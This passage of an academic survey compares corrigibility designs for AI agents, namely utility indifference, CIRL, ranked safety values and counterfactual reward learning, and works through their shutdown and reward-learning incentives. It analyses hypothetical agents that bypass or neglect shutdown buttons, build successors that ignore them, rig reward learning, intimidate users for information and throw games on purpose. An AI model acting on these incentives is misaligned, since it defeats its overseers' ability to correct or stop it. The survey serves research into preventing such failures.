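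The methods still have some of the same effects on planning. Soares and colleagues prove that their compensated agent chooses the same first action as a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press the button.

### Why the agent lets the button break

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no reason to make sure the button works. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent could make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button, but it has no incentive to do so.

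Suppose adding this feature delays the project slightly, which lowers its value from 10 to 9.99. If someone presses the button, U_S gives 0 if the machinery stops, as it does with the feature, and −1,000 if it keeps running. The correction term is then 9.99 with the feature and 1,010 without it. After a press, the agent therefore ends up with 9.99 if it included the feature and 10 if it didn't, so it leaves the feature out. A larger penalty in U_S would not help, because the correction term would increase by the same amount.

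The same calculation applies when the agent rewrites its own code or builds a successor. Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to stay indifferent through each rewrite unless it had some special reason not to, but warned that this was not guaranteed. But Soares and colleagues found that even a small saving gives their agent enough reason to build a successor that ignores the button. They add that Armstrong's later version of the method avoids this failure but still makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

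*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a slight gain in reward can lead an agent to bypass its shutdown button. In one of the paper's games, an AI system has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. If it reaches the button, it always obeys a shutdown instruction, and it then receives the reward it would have expected from continuing. If going around the button slightly reduces its reward, the faulty system lets itself be shut down, and the human can gain 0.9 on average. If going around slightly increases its reward, perhaps because the system can reuse the button's hardware, the faulty system does so. The human then loses 50 in one game out of twenty, and no strategy gives the human a positive average.

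A designer might raise the compensating reward to match what the agent could get by avoiding shutdown. Carey objects that an agent kept indifferent often has no preferred action, so the design does not determine what it will do. The human could break ties, but would then have to decide whenever the agent's action could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

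### Plans that leave out the correction

A compensated agent also has no reason to prepare for a correction it foresees. Like a TI-ignoring agent, it may begin a job that is dangerous to interrupt, even if it knows someone will probably interrupt it.

Soares and colleagues found that the correction term can also lead an agent to arrange for its own button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the agent sees the result at the same moment it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the correction term gives the agent the same 10. The agent now expects 10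 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

An agent of this kind might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail. If it could not reach its shutdown button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck so that people would press the button. It would also have a reason to interfere with people who tend to shut it down after what it regards as good news.

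This problem comes from averaging over the cases in which nobody presses the button, since the agent can influence which cases those are. Soares and colleagues think that counterfactual reasoning might fix it, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, which starts from the history up to the moment of change, suggests how. If the agent has already seen tails, carrying on is worth 0, so the payment brings its total to 0 and the agent gains nothing from the arm. The agent would still have no reason to maintain the button, because the payment makes up for whatever the agent loses by being corrected.

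### Getting the amount right

Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 if it carries on and 2 after a correction, but the designers misjudge the difference and compensate it with 7 instead of 8. A correction then leaves it 1 worse off, so it would give up anything less than 0.4 to reduce the chance of a correction from 50% to 10%. If they compensated it with 9, it would give up as much to raise the chance from 50% to 90%. Soares and colleagues observe that approximate compensation may be enough when the agent must give up a lot to manipulate the outcome, but that it must become more exact as manipulation requires the agent to give up less.

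The right payment depends on what the agent expects, even if the agent is wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require designers to calculate it using the agent's own model of the world. Armstrong doubted that humans could sort the possible futures the way the calculation requires. An AI could do it better, but leaving the task to the AI could be dangerous, especially if it is also changing itself.

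Armstrong's formula also fails if the agent becomes certain that the correction will happen, because no futures without a correction remain to average over and the calculation divides zero by zero. Armstrong suggested tying the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. That would suit a randomly triggered shutdown better than a button that people press when they see something wrong.

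Even a correct payment is fragile, because an agent that deleted the payment rule would neither gain nor lose expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward function:

C = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε)V(R′, h).

With ε = 0.01 and values of 10 and 2, the payment is 8.02 and the agent ends up with 10.02. The extra 0.02 makes the rule more stable, but it would also give the agent a slight reason to bring about any change whose timing it could influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof for the original formula covers only a change at a fixed time. The corrigibility transformation, a later design, also uses a small bonus for accepting updates.

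### Ranking deference above the task

Soares and colleagues trace the neglected button to a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements. Keeping successors obedient takes time and effort, and an agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button will not make that effort. Requiring obedience above everything else would not work either, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They also reject penalties for deception or for blocking the button, since the agent would still have a reason to search for methods the penalties did not cover.

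In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal, which means giving up the third requirement. An agent that escaped human control would then shut itself down rather than harm anyone. The agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this danger is not so serious.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference above the task. In the basic game, an assistant can propose an action and wait for approval, act without approval and disable its off switch, or turn itself off. Neither the assistant nor the human sees the whole state of the world. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms.

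| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| U_1, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or turning itself off |
| U_2, switch access | Minus the size of any change in the probability that the switch works |
| U_3, truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| U_4, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether shutdown is still possible |
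| U_5, task | Ordinary task utility, between −B and B |

The second and fourth terms measure change against what would happen if the assistant did nothing. The weights, α_1 to α_5, decrease down the table, with gaps large enough that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer, tell the truth or keep impact low. For example, suppose B is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An assistant that waits gets at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if everything else goes as badly as possible. One that acts without approval gets at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. Nayebi proves that, with suitable gaps, every optimal assistant waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, however the human behaves.

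The proof secures obedience by having the assistant ask before every action, which is the loss of autonomy that Carey objected to. The design gives the assistant a reason not to damage the switch, but the second term counts changes in either direction, so the formula penalizes repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one. Successors are corrigible because Nayebi defines the action that creates them so that they inherit the same five terms. The proof does not show that the assistant would prefer obedient successors to others it could build.

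Nayebi extends the result to games with many rounds, where the assistant has learned the five terms imperfectly. The chance of a failure then stays below a bound proportional to the errors in learning and planning. The proof works only if later rounds count for much less than the present one. Nayebi puts the highest workable discount at 1/3, meaning that each round counts for a third as much as the one before, and suggests capping rewards if the discount is higher. The ranking appears to lower this limit to below 1/9, because the safety margin for U_4 is at most α_4, while all four safety weights, each at least α_4, add to the possible value of later rounds. Even at 1/3, the bound for ten rounds is almost 30,000 times the bound for one, so it is informative only if the errors are tiny.

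An obedient assistant can still do harm. If the human approves everything and every approved action is worth −2, the assistant meets the requirements and the human loses 2 each time. To show that the human benefits in a single round, Nayebi assumes that the human refuses any action expected to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. Over many rounds, the guarantee also requires the expected task utility in every safe round to be at least B. Since B is the maximum, every safe round must have the highest possible expected task utility.

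Nayebi motivates the design with a theorem about reward tampering. It shows that a standard agent will always replace all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, if it can. The proofs for the ranked design assume that tampering cannot change how the assistant is scored, since they use the original five terms in every round. Nayebi suggests hard-coding these terms into the assistant. The 2026 version of Nayebi's paper adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

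If an attacker overwrites the terms, the guarantees no longer apply. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and constructs an agent that misbehaves only if that program eventually halts. A checker that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. It is feasible to check a limited number of steps, and Nayebi recommended repeated audits of this kind in a talk on the paper, though an agent that passes one could still misbehave later.

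## Treating the intended reward as a fixed fact to be learned

A TI-ignoring agent leaves a broken receiver unrepaired, and a compensated agent lets its shutdown button fail, because neither expects to lose anything by missing a correction. An agent would have a reason to keep corrections coming if it needed the information in them. Direct learning, as Everitt and colleagues call it, creates this need by changing what the agent maximises. At time k, the agent maximises the expected value of

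R(S_(k+1); θ_int) + … + R(S_m; θ_int),

where θ_int is the intended reward function. The design treats θ_int as a fact that already holds before the agent acts, so the agent cannot change it. The agent cannot observe it either. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and treats whatever the user provides, such as corrections, demonstrations or spoken instructions, as evidence about which candidate is right.

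### The reward function moves out of reach

In the new causal diagram, θ_int has an arrow to every reward, and the nodes for the implemented reward functions θ_1, θ_2 and θ_3 are gone. θ_int also has arrows to new nodes, D_1, D_2 and so on, which stand for the data the user provides at each step. These data also depend on the state and on the agent's latest action. The agent observes the data, so dotted arrows run from them to its later actions.

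No path leads from an action to θ_int, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the reward function. It can still influence the data, through the path

A_1 → D_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3.

A similar path gave the TI-considering agent a reason to protect its reward function, because its later action might serve a different objective. Here both actions serve the same objective, and the data affect rewards only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about θ_int.

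This conclusion relies on three assumptions similar to those behind current-reward-function optimisation. The data must not affect the world directly. If the user's data were a shopping list that a shop also read, for example, the agent could gain by altering the list. The rewards must not depend on the data, and θ_int must not affect how the state develops.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learning agent gains nothing by flipping a parameter tile. The user wants the same objects whatever the tile shows, and the agent knows that it flipped the tile itself, so the new value is not evidence of what the user wants. If the agent knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible.

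### Planning to find out

To choose an action, the agent considers every available policy and predicts the sequences of states, actions and user data that might follow, up to the last time step. It applies Bayes' rule to each complete sequence:

P(θ_int | states, data, actions) ∝ P(θ_int) × P(states, data | θ_int, actions).

The last factor is the likelihood, the probability of the data if a given candidate is the right one. The agent then scores each state in the sequence by its average reward over the candidates, weighted by the probabilities it has just calculated. It adds up these scores, averages the totals over the sequences each policy might produce, and takes the first action of the policy with the highest average.

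Suppose the agent in the grid thinks there is a 40% chance that the user wants diamonds and no rocks, and a 60% chance of the reverse. The grid has one diamond and two rocks to bring in. If we ignore walking time, the agent's plans have the following expected rewards per step.

| Plan | Scored with what the agent would know by the end | Scored with today's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in both rocks | 0.4 | 0.4 |
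| Bring in the diamond | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Visit the user, then bring in what the user wants | 1.6 | 0.16 |

To value a visit to the user correctly, the agent has to account for what it would learn in each predicted future. The last column shows an agent that instead scores every predicted future with its best guess of θ_int from the data so far. That guess gives the diamond −0.2 and the two rocks 0.4. If the user turned out to want diamonds, the agent would bring in the diamond, but the current guess would still score this as −0.2. The agent therefore sees no value in learning and goes straight for the rocks. Everitt and colleagues point out that this design produces a TI-ignoring agent.

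The rule that turns data into beliefs is also part of the agent's code, so the agent might have a reason to change it. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues have the agent apply its current learning rule to all the data it predicts, much as a current-reward-function agent applies its current reward function to every predicted state.

### A game in which only one player knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns direct learning into a game between a human and a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. A robot that adopted the inferred function as its own might watch a person make coffee in the morning and start seeking coffee for itself. In the game, both players act at each step and both receive the human's reward, so the robot aims to maximise that reward. Only the human knows the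 reward parameter θ, which never changes.

The human benefits from teaching the robot because they share a reward. In one example, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot assumes that the human works this way, and begins with every value of θ equally likely, it will estimate θ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. People who know that a robot is learning from them therefore have a reason not to behave as the robot assumes.

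### Banker or doctor

Agents can also learn reward functions in ways that leave them some control over the result. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability once the agent's complete history h of actions and observations is known. A process is uninfluenceable if this probability comes entirely from facts about the environment, μ:

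P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's history affects its beliefs about the environment, but the environment alone determines the reward function. Direct learning fits this definition because it treats θ_int as one of the facts about the environment.

A process is unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, every policy leads to the same expected reward function, and riggable otherwise. The expected reward function gives each history the average of the rewards that the possible reward functions would give it.

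In the paper's example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to choose and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. The same learning rule falls into a different class depending on what the child already believes about the parents.

| The child's prior belief | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | Learning process |
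|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

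If the parents agree, the child finds out which answer they share. If they answer independently, the child cannot expect to gain by asking one rather than the other. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the environment determines it. With the third prior, the child knows both answers and can therefore choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

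Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent gathering evidence about a fixed fact may become more or less confident, but the average of the beliefs it expects to hold afterwards must equal its present belief. The agent's policy can change how much it learns, but not this average.

An unriggable process is not always uninfluenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected rewards, and so the same optimal behaviour, if they can enlarge the set of possible environments and choose new reward functions. In the example of the parents who answer independently, the new reward function gives a child who becomes a banker 14.5 if both parents would say "banker" and 5.5 if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from one parent considers these cases equally likely, so the expected reward is still 10. The new process is formally uninfluenceable,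 but the facts the child learns about are now artificial mixtures of the rewards for the two careers.

### Losing on purpose and paying to be told

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and normally the agent's goal is to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the goals, so that it will play White but want Black to win, or the reverse. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But because losing a chess game deliberately is much easier than winning one, the agent swaps the goals and then loses on purpose.

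An uninfluenceable process rules this out, because if the coin lands heads, that alone would have to determine the goal. Here the goal also depends on what the agent did before the toss.

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is the goal. Asking the mother then yields 9 by the banker's reward function and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father yields 10 and 1, so asking the father is better by both. The child still asks the mother, because that makes banking the goal and yields 9, while asking the father makes medicine the goal and yields only 1.

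Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way. They also prove that a single relabelling can make any riggable process lead to such a sacrifice. A relabelling keeps the rule for learning but changes which reward functions its outcomes stand for, in a way that preserves averages between them. A riggable process may therefore look harmless with the rewards its designers chose, but some other choice would lead the agent to accept a certain loss.

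A direct learner that already knew both answers would learn nothing by asking, so it would not pay 1 to hear one of them. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. (The paper also gives a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the result it would have had under a fixed default policy.)

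### From asking to interrogating

In the grid example, hearing from the user raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 1.6 per step. Over 100 steps that adds 120, so the agent would give up any smaller amount of reward to get the answer. Designers often want this. If a direct learner's receiver breaks, the learner repairs it whenever it expects to gain more reward from the next message than it loses by making the repair. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that is unsure of its goal may plan for several possible reward functions at once, which may make it more careful about side effects.

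Everitt and colleagues note that the same motive can lead an agent to question a user by force. An uninfluenceable learning process keeps the agent from deliberately steering which reward function it infers, but not from speeding up its learning by undesirable means. The agent will refrain only if its candidate reward functions penalize harming the user heavily enough, and candidates that differ only in how they value rocks and diamonds don't penalize it at all.

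The motive to keep the receiver working also fades as the agent becomes more certain of the intended reward. Once it gives one candidate reward a probability of 1, no message can change its plans, so it would not make even a small effort to repair the receiver. If that candidate is wrong, the agent loses its incentive to receive corrections when the user most needs to make them.

### Why the designer has to supply the likelihood

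An agent can learn from experience how its actions change the world, because it sees the results. But it never sees θ_int or the rewards that follow from it, so it cannot learn in this way how the user's data depend on θ_int. The designer has to supply that likelihood.

Observing more human behaviour would not remove this difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person's reward function from their planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. Suppose the user in the grid sets the rock parameter to −1. A user who dislikes rocks and acts sensibly would do this, and so would a user who likes rocks and always does the opposite of what would serve that preference. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. The likelihood of some behaviour is

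P(behaviour | θ) = Σ_p P(behaviour | θ, p) P(p),

where p ranges over the possible planners, and it has no definite value until someone decides how probable each planner is.

Preferring simple explanations of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their reward function. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions.

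A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, choosing each action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(a; θ)), where Q is the value of the action to someone with reward function θ and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from this model. Everitt and colleagues object that this likelihood does not describe data the agent has tampered with. For example, a user who is free to speak might say "diamonds" 90% of the time if they want diamonds and 10% of the time if they don't, while an intimidated user says it regardless. An agent that starts out undecided should learn nothing from the intimidated user, but if it uses the likelihood for a free one, it becomes 90% sure that the user wants diamonds. If it can also predict that threats produce this answer, the process becomes riggable, and the agent can steer what it learns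 toward whichever goal is easier to achieve.

Ordinary behaviour also departs from the assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning a task while the system observes them, so their early actions are poor guides to what they want. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors many such models tolerate.

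### Corrections the agent dismisses

A wrong likelihood can leave the user unable to correct the agent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives the example of a human and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2.

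The robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone. Someone who wanted the first shape would certainly place a block at the side, and someone who wanted the second would do so half the time, since either order would work. When the human places a block at the side, the robot's probability for the first shape therefore rises to

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the second shape, so it completes that shape by placing its block on top. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot completes the second shape by placing its block at the side. The human cannot get the first shape built whenever the robot's initial probability for it is below 1/3.

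The remedy is to give the robot a likelihood that assumes the human is trying to teach it. The robot then reasons that a block at the side must mean the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have made this clear by starting on top, which they could do without any loss. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this resolves the robot's uncertainty in one step, whatever its prior, in games where the human can signal any goal without loss and is almost perfectly rational.

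The list of candidate reward functions can be wrong as well. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) opens with the example of a self-driving car that should not hand over control when a child switches on manual mode by accident. The paper proves that if people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot with a correct model does better by inferring what they want than by always obeying. But suppose the robot judges its options by two features, and three options score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting of the features makes the middle option the single best, so the robot will never follow an order to take it. The person may have a good reason for the order that involves a third feature, which the robot's model lacks.

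In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less often than they should have, and sometimes earned less than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often and still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if that order were its only evidence. A robot that picks the reward function under which the order is most likely should nearly always pass. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

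Carey objects that the test can miss other errors. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one. It will still predict every order correctly, so it will pass the test and keep doing the wrong thing indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore instructions to shut down.

An error in the reward formula can have the same effect. In Carey's games with a sign error, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The faulty robot calculates 2 + 52θ, so it always rates the risky action higher and treats an order to take the safe one as a random mistake. It also ignores shutdown orders unless its designers have hard-coded it to obey them. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

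Carey's preferred safeguard is a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system would need some small incentive to keep the module, and Carey leaves open how to provide it. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining direct learning with a TI-ignoring attitude to changes in the learning process. If the process began to cause problems, the user could replace it with one that always returned the current reward function, and the agent would not resist. But the agent would also have no reason to keep this override working, even while it made great efforts to obtain data through the ordinary channel.

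## Using the feedback that would have come under a fixed default policy

A direct learner never observes the intended reward function, so it depends on the likelihood its designers supply. Everitt and colleagues describe another design, in which the agent maximises the reward function its users would have given it if it had followed a default policy, a fixed way of acting that the designers choose in advance. The agent can learn to predict this reward function from experience.

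Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what the note said then, so it can only try to find out. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write an easy goal and put that in. They could instead tell it to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there, so the agent gains nothing by writing it.

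### Turning any learning process into a counterfactual one

Armstrong and colleagues show that the same step makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The original process gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h), once the agent's complete history h is known. The designers choose a default policy π and define, for each possible environment μ,

P_π(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h).

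The formula applies the original learning rule to each history that the default policy might produce in that environment, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely its history is. The agent's real actions do not appear in the formula, and the agent uses its real history only to work out which environment it is in.

The child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If the default policy is to ask the mother, and she would say "banker", then banking is the goal even if the child actually asks the father and he says "doctor". The chess player who could swap its goals before the coin toss also gains nothing by doing so. If the default policy is to do nothing, heads makes winning with White the goal, whatever the player did before the toss.

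The method also closes a loophole that let a compensated agent profit from pressing its own button after bad news. In Armstrong's *simplified explanation of stratification*, an agent plans to buy a lottery ticket, then write one goal on a sheet of paper if the ticket wins and another if it loses. An agent that evaluated the first goal only in cases where that goal ends up on the paper would count only winning tickets. A counterfactual agent uses the goal that would have been on the paper if it had done nothing. That goal does not depend on the ticket, so the agent expects to win no more often than anyone else.

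### Two worlds in one diagram

The causal diagram for this design is a twin network, which contains two copies of most nodes. One copy represents the actual world, where the agent chooses its actions. The other represents a hypothetical world, where the default policy chooses them. The two worlds share whatever was settled before the agent acted, such as the initial state and what the users want. If θ̃_t is the reward parameter in the hypothetical world, the agent at time k maximises the expected value of

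R(S_(k+1); θ̃_(k+1)) + … + R(S_m; θ̃_m).

The states come from the actual world and the reward parameters, θ̃, from the hypothetical one. The agent's actions cannot influence θ̃, which changes the possible routes to reward as follows.

| Path | What the agent would be doing | Still leads to reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A_1 → S_2 → R_2 | Changing the world | Yes |
| A_1 → θ_2 → R_2 | Rewriting its reward function | No |
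| A_1 → S_2 → θ_3 → R_3 | Influencing the next update | No |
| A_1 → θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3 | Learning from an update, then acting on it | Yes |

The last path passes through the agent's own later action, so the only incentive it creates is to make the real reward function more informative about the hypothetical one. Everitt and colleagues prove this under the same three assumptions about the reward function that they use for current-reward-function optimisation.

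To choose an action, the agent goes through these steps for each policy it might follow:

1. It predicts the states and the user feedback that the policy would lead to.
2. From this predicted record and everything it has already observed, it infers the hidden facts that shape the feedback, such as what the user wants.
3. It returns to the initial state, keeps those facts fixed, and predicts the feedback the default policy would have produced.
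4. It passes this hypothetical feedback to a reward model, an ordinary program that turns feedback into reward parameters.
5. It uses those parameters to score the states it predicted in the first step, and adds up the scores.

The agent then takes the first action of the policy with the highest expected total.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid that has two sources of feedback: an expert who truthfully says which objects the user wants, and a fool who approves of everything. An agent that treats all feedback as true will usually ask the fool and then bring in both rocks and diamonds. A direct learner avoids this only if it has a likelihood function under which the fool's answers are correctly uninformative. The counterfactual agent has a default policy that stays in the left half of the grid, where only the expert can be found.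 Once the agent has explored the grid and learned how both respond, it can predict what the expert would have said under that policy and use the prediction to score its plans.

The reward model can use the hypothetical feedback as given because a safe policy produced it. In the second step, the agent still estimates what the user wants, but only to predict feedback. An error in that estimate does no harm if the predicted feedback stays the same.

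### Asking a parent in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money lies directly north of it and a stethoscope directly south. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for every move. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

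The standard agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its reward function. Until then, it gives each reward function a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent applies the same learning process to what would have happened under a default policy of moving east three times, which leads to the mother and then into the wall. Its reward function is therefore whatever the mother would have said.

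The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setup. The table shows the values of the policies the agents learned. The last two columns treat the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agents know about the parents | What the standard agent does | Value it assigns to this | Its true value | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
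| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent takes four extra moves to hear the answer, because its learning rule responds only to answers it has received.

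When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Without asking, it values the money at half of 10, far more than the stethoscope would bring. It takes the money and expects a reward of 4.9, but under the doctor's reward function it gets only the penalty for moving. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say, so it goes directly to the stethoscope.

If the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent gets −0.3. Otherwise it gets 9.7 or 0.7, so its true reward averages 2.45. The counterfactual agent takes a larger penalty to walk to the mother, but it gets the answer that counts. When the parents always agree, the father's answer reveals the mother's, so the two agents behave identically.

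These comparisons depend on the default policy, because it also defines which answer is correct. If the default had been to visit the father, the standard agent in the third case would have scored its full 5.2. In the first case, the doctor's reward function would then have been correct, and the standard agent's trip to the mother and the money would have scored −0.5. The experiment therefore shows that the counterfactual agent pursues the goal its default policy defines, but not that this goal is desirable.

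The agent also decides whether an answer is worth getting. In the third case, going straight for the money would give the counterfactual agent 4.9 on average, only 0.1 less than asking the mother first. If she stood one square further away, asking first would give it 4.8, so it would take the money without asking.

### Choosing the default policy

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two standard default policies. An inactive policy always takes a null action with no impact, and a pure learning policy follows a script for finding out what the users want. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the user has to correct the agent's initial reward for rocks, the choice of default policy determines what the agent ends up pursuing.

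| Default policy | Reward function it leads to | What the agent then does | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Rewards rocks, penalises diamonds | Brings in both rocks | −2 |
| Go to the user and stay there | Rewards diamonds, penalises rocks | Brings in the diamond | 1 |
| Step once on the diamond parameter's tile, then stay away | Rewards both | Brings in everything | −1 |

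An inactive default policy influences nobody, but on this grid it also never receives the user's correction. The agent will then pursue rocks even if it happens to cross the user's tile and the user corrects it. If the default policy instead interferes with the reward function, the agent adopts the goal that the interference would have produced, even though it never has to interfere itself.

Everitt and colleagues choose the default policy in which the agent goes to the user and stays there. For harder settings, they suggest training a default policy in a sandboxed simulation until it is reasonably competent, but no better than a human. An agent following such a policy would do enough to get useful feedback but would not be skilled enough to manipulate the people who give it.

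A pure learning policy could be much more dangerous if anyone ran it. Armstrong imagines one that takes people apart to see what they prefer. The agent only has to predict what this policy would find. If it predicts that people prefer not to be taken apart, it will leave them alone and try to deduce their other preferences. This protection works only if the policy would report those preferences correctly. If the policy would coerce people into approving of it, the agent would get a reward function that rewards following that policy.

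Even "doing nothing" needs a definition, because an agent that produces no output might look broken, and its users might repair it or switch on a different one. Armstrong suggests that the default could instead be some outside event that prevented anyone from switching the agent on. The agent then also wouldn't have to reason about what would happen if its own program chose differently.

### Predicting a world that never happens

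The agent has to predict the hypothetical world from its experience of the actual one. Everitt and colleagues expect this to be possible if the users' updates come from stable causal mechanisms that the agent can learn and that work the same way in both worlds. The design's main advantage over direct learning is that the agent can watch its implemented reward function change and learn what makes it change.

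Experience may not settle what feedback the default policy would have produced. Suppose a child can ask only one parent, and each parent says "banker" half the time. The child can't tell whether the parents always agree or answer independently, because both theories predict the same results whichever parent the child asks. Suppose also that the default is to ask the mother, but the child asks the father and hears "banker". The mother would certainly have said "banker" too if the parents always agree, but there is only a one-half chance of that if they answer independently. Armstrong and O'Rourke call two models of the world equivalent when they predict the same results under every policy, and they define the counterfactual relative to one particular model. Designers who avoid specifying a likelihood may therefore have to make a similar choice when they specify the causal model.

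The data may also contain few examples of the default behaviour. An agent that always works has no record of what people do when it is idle. It could follow its default policy at random times to collect this data, but this takes time away from its task and exposes users to whatever the default does.

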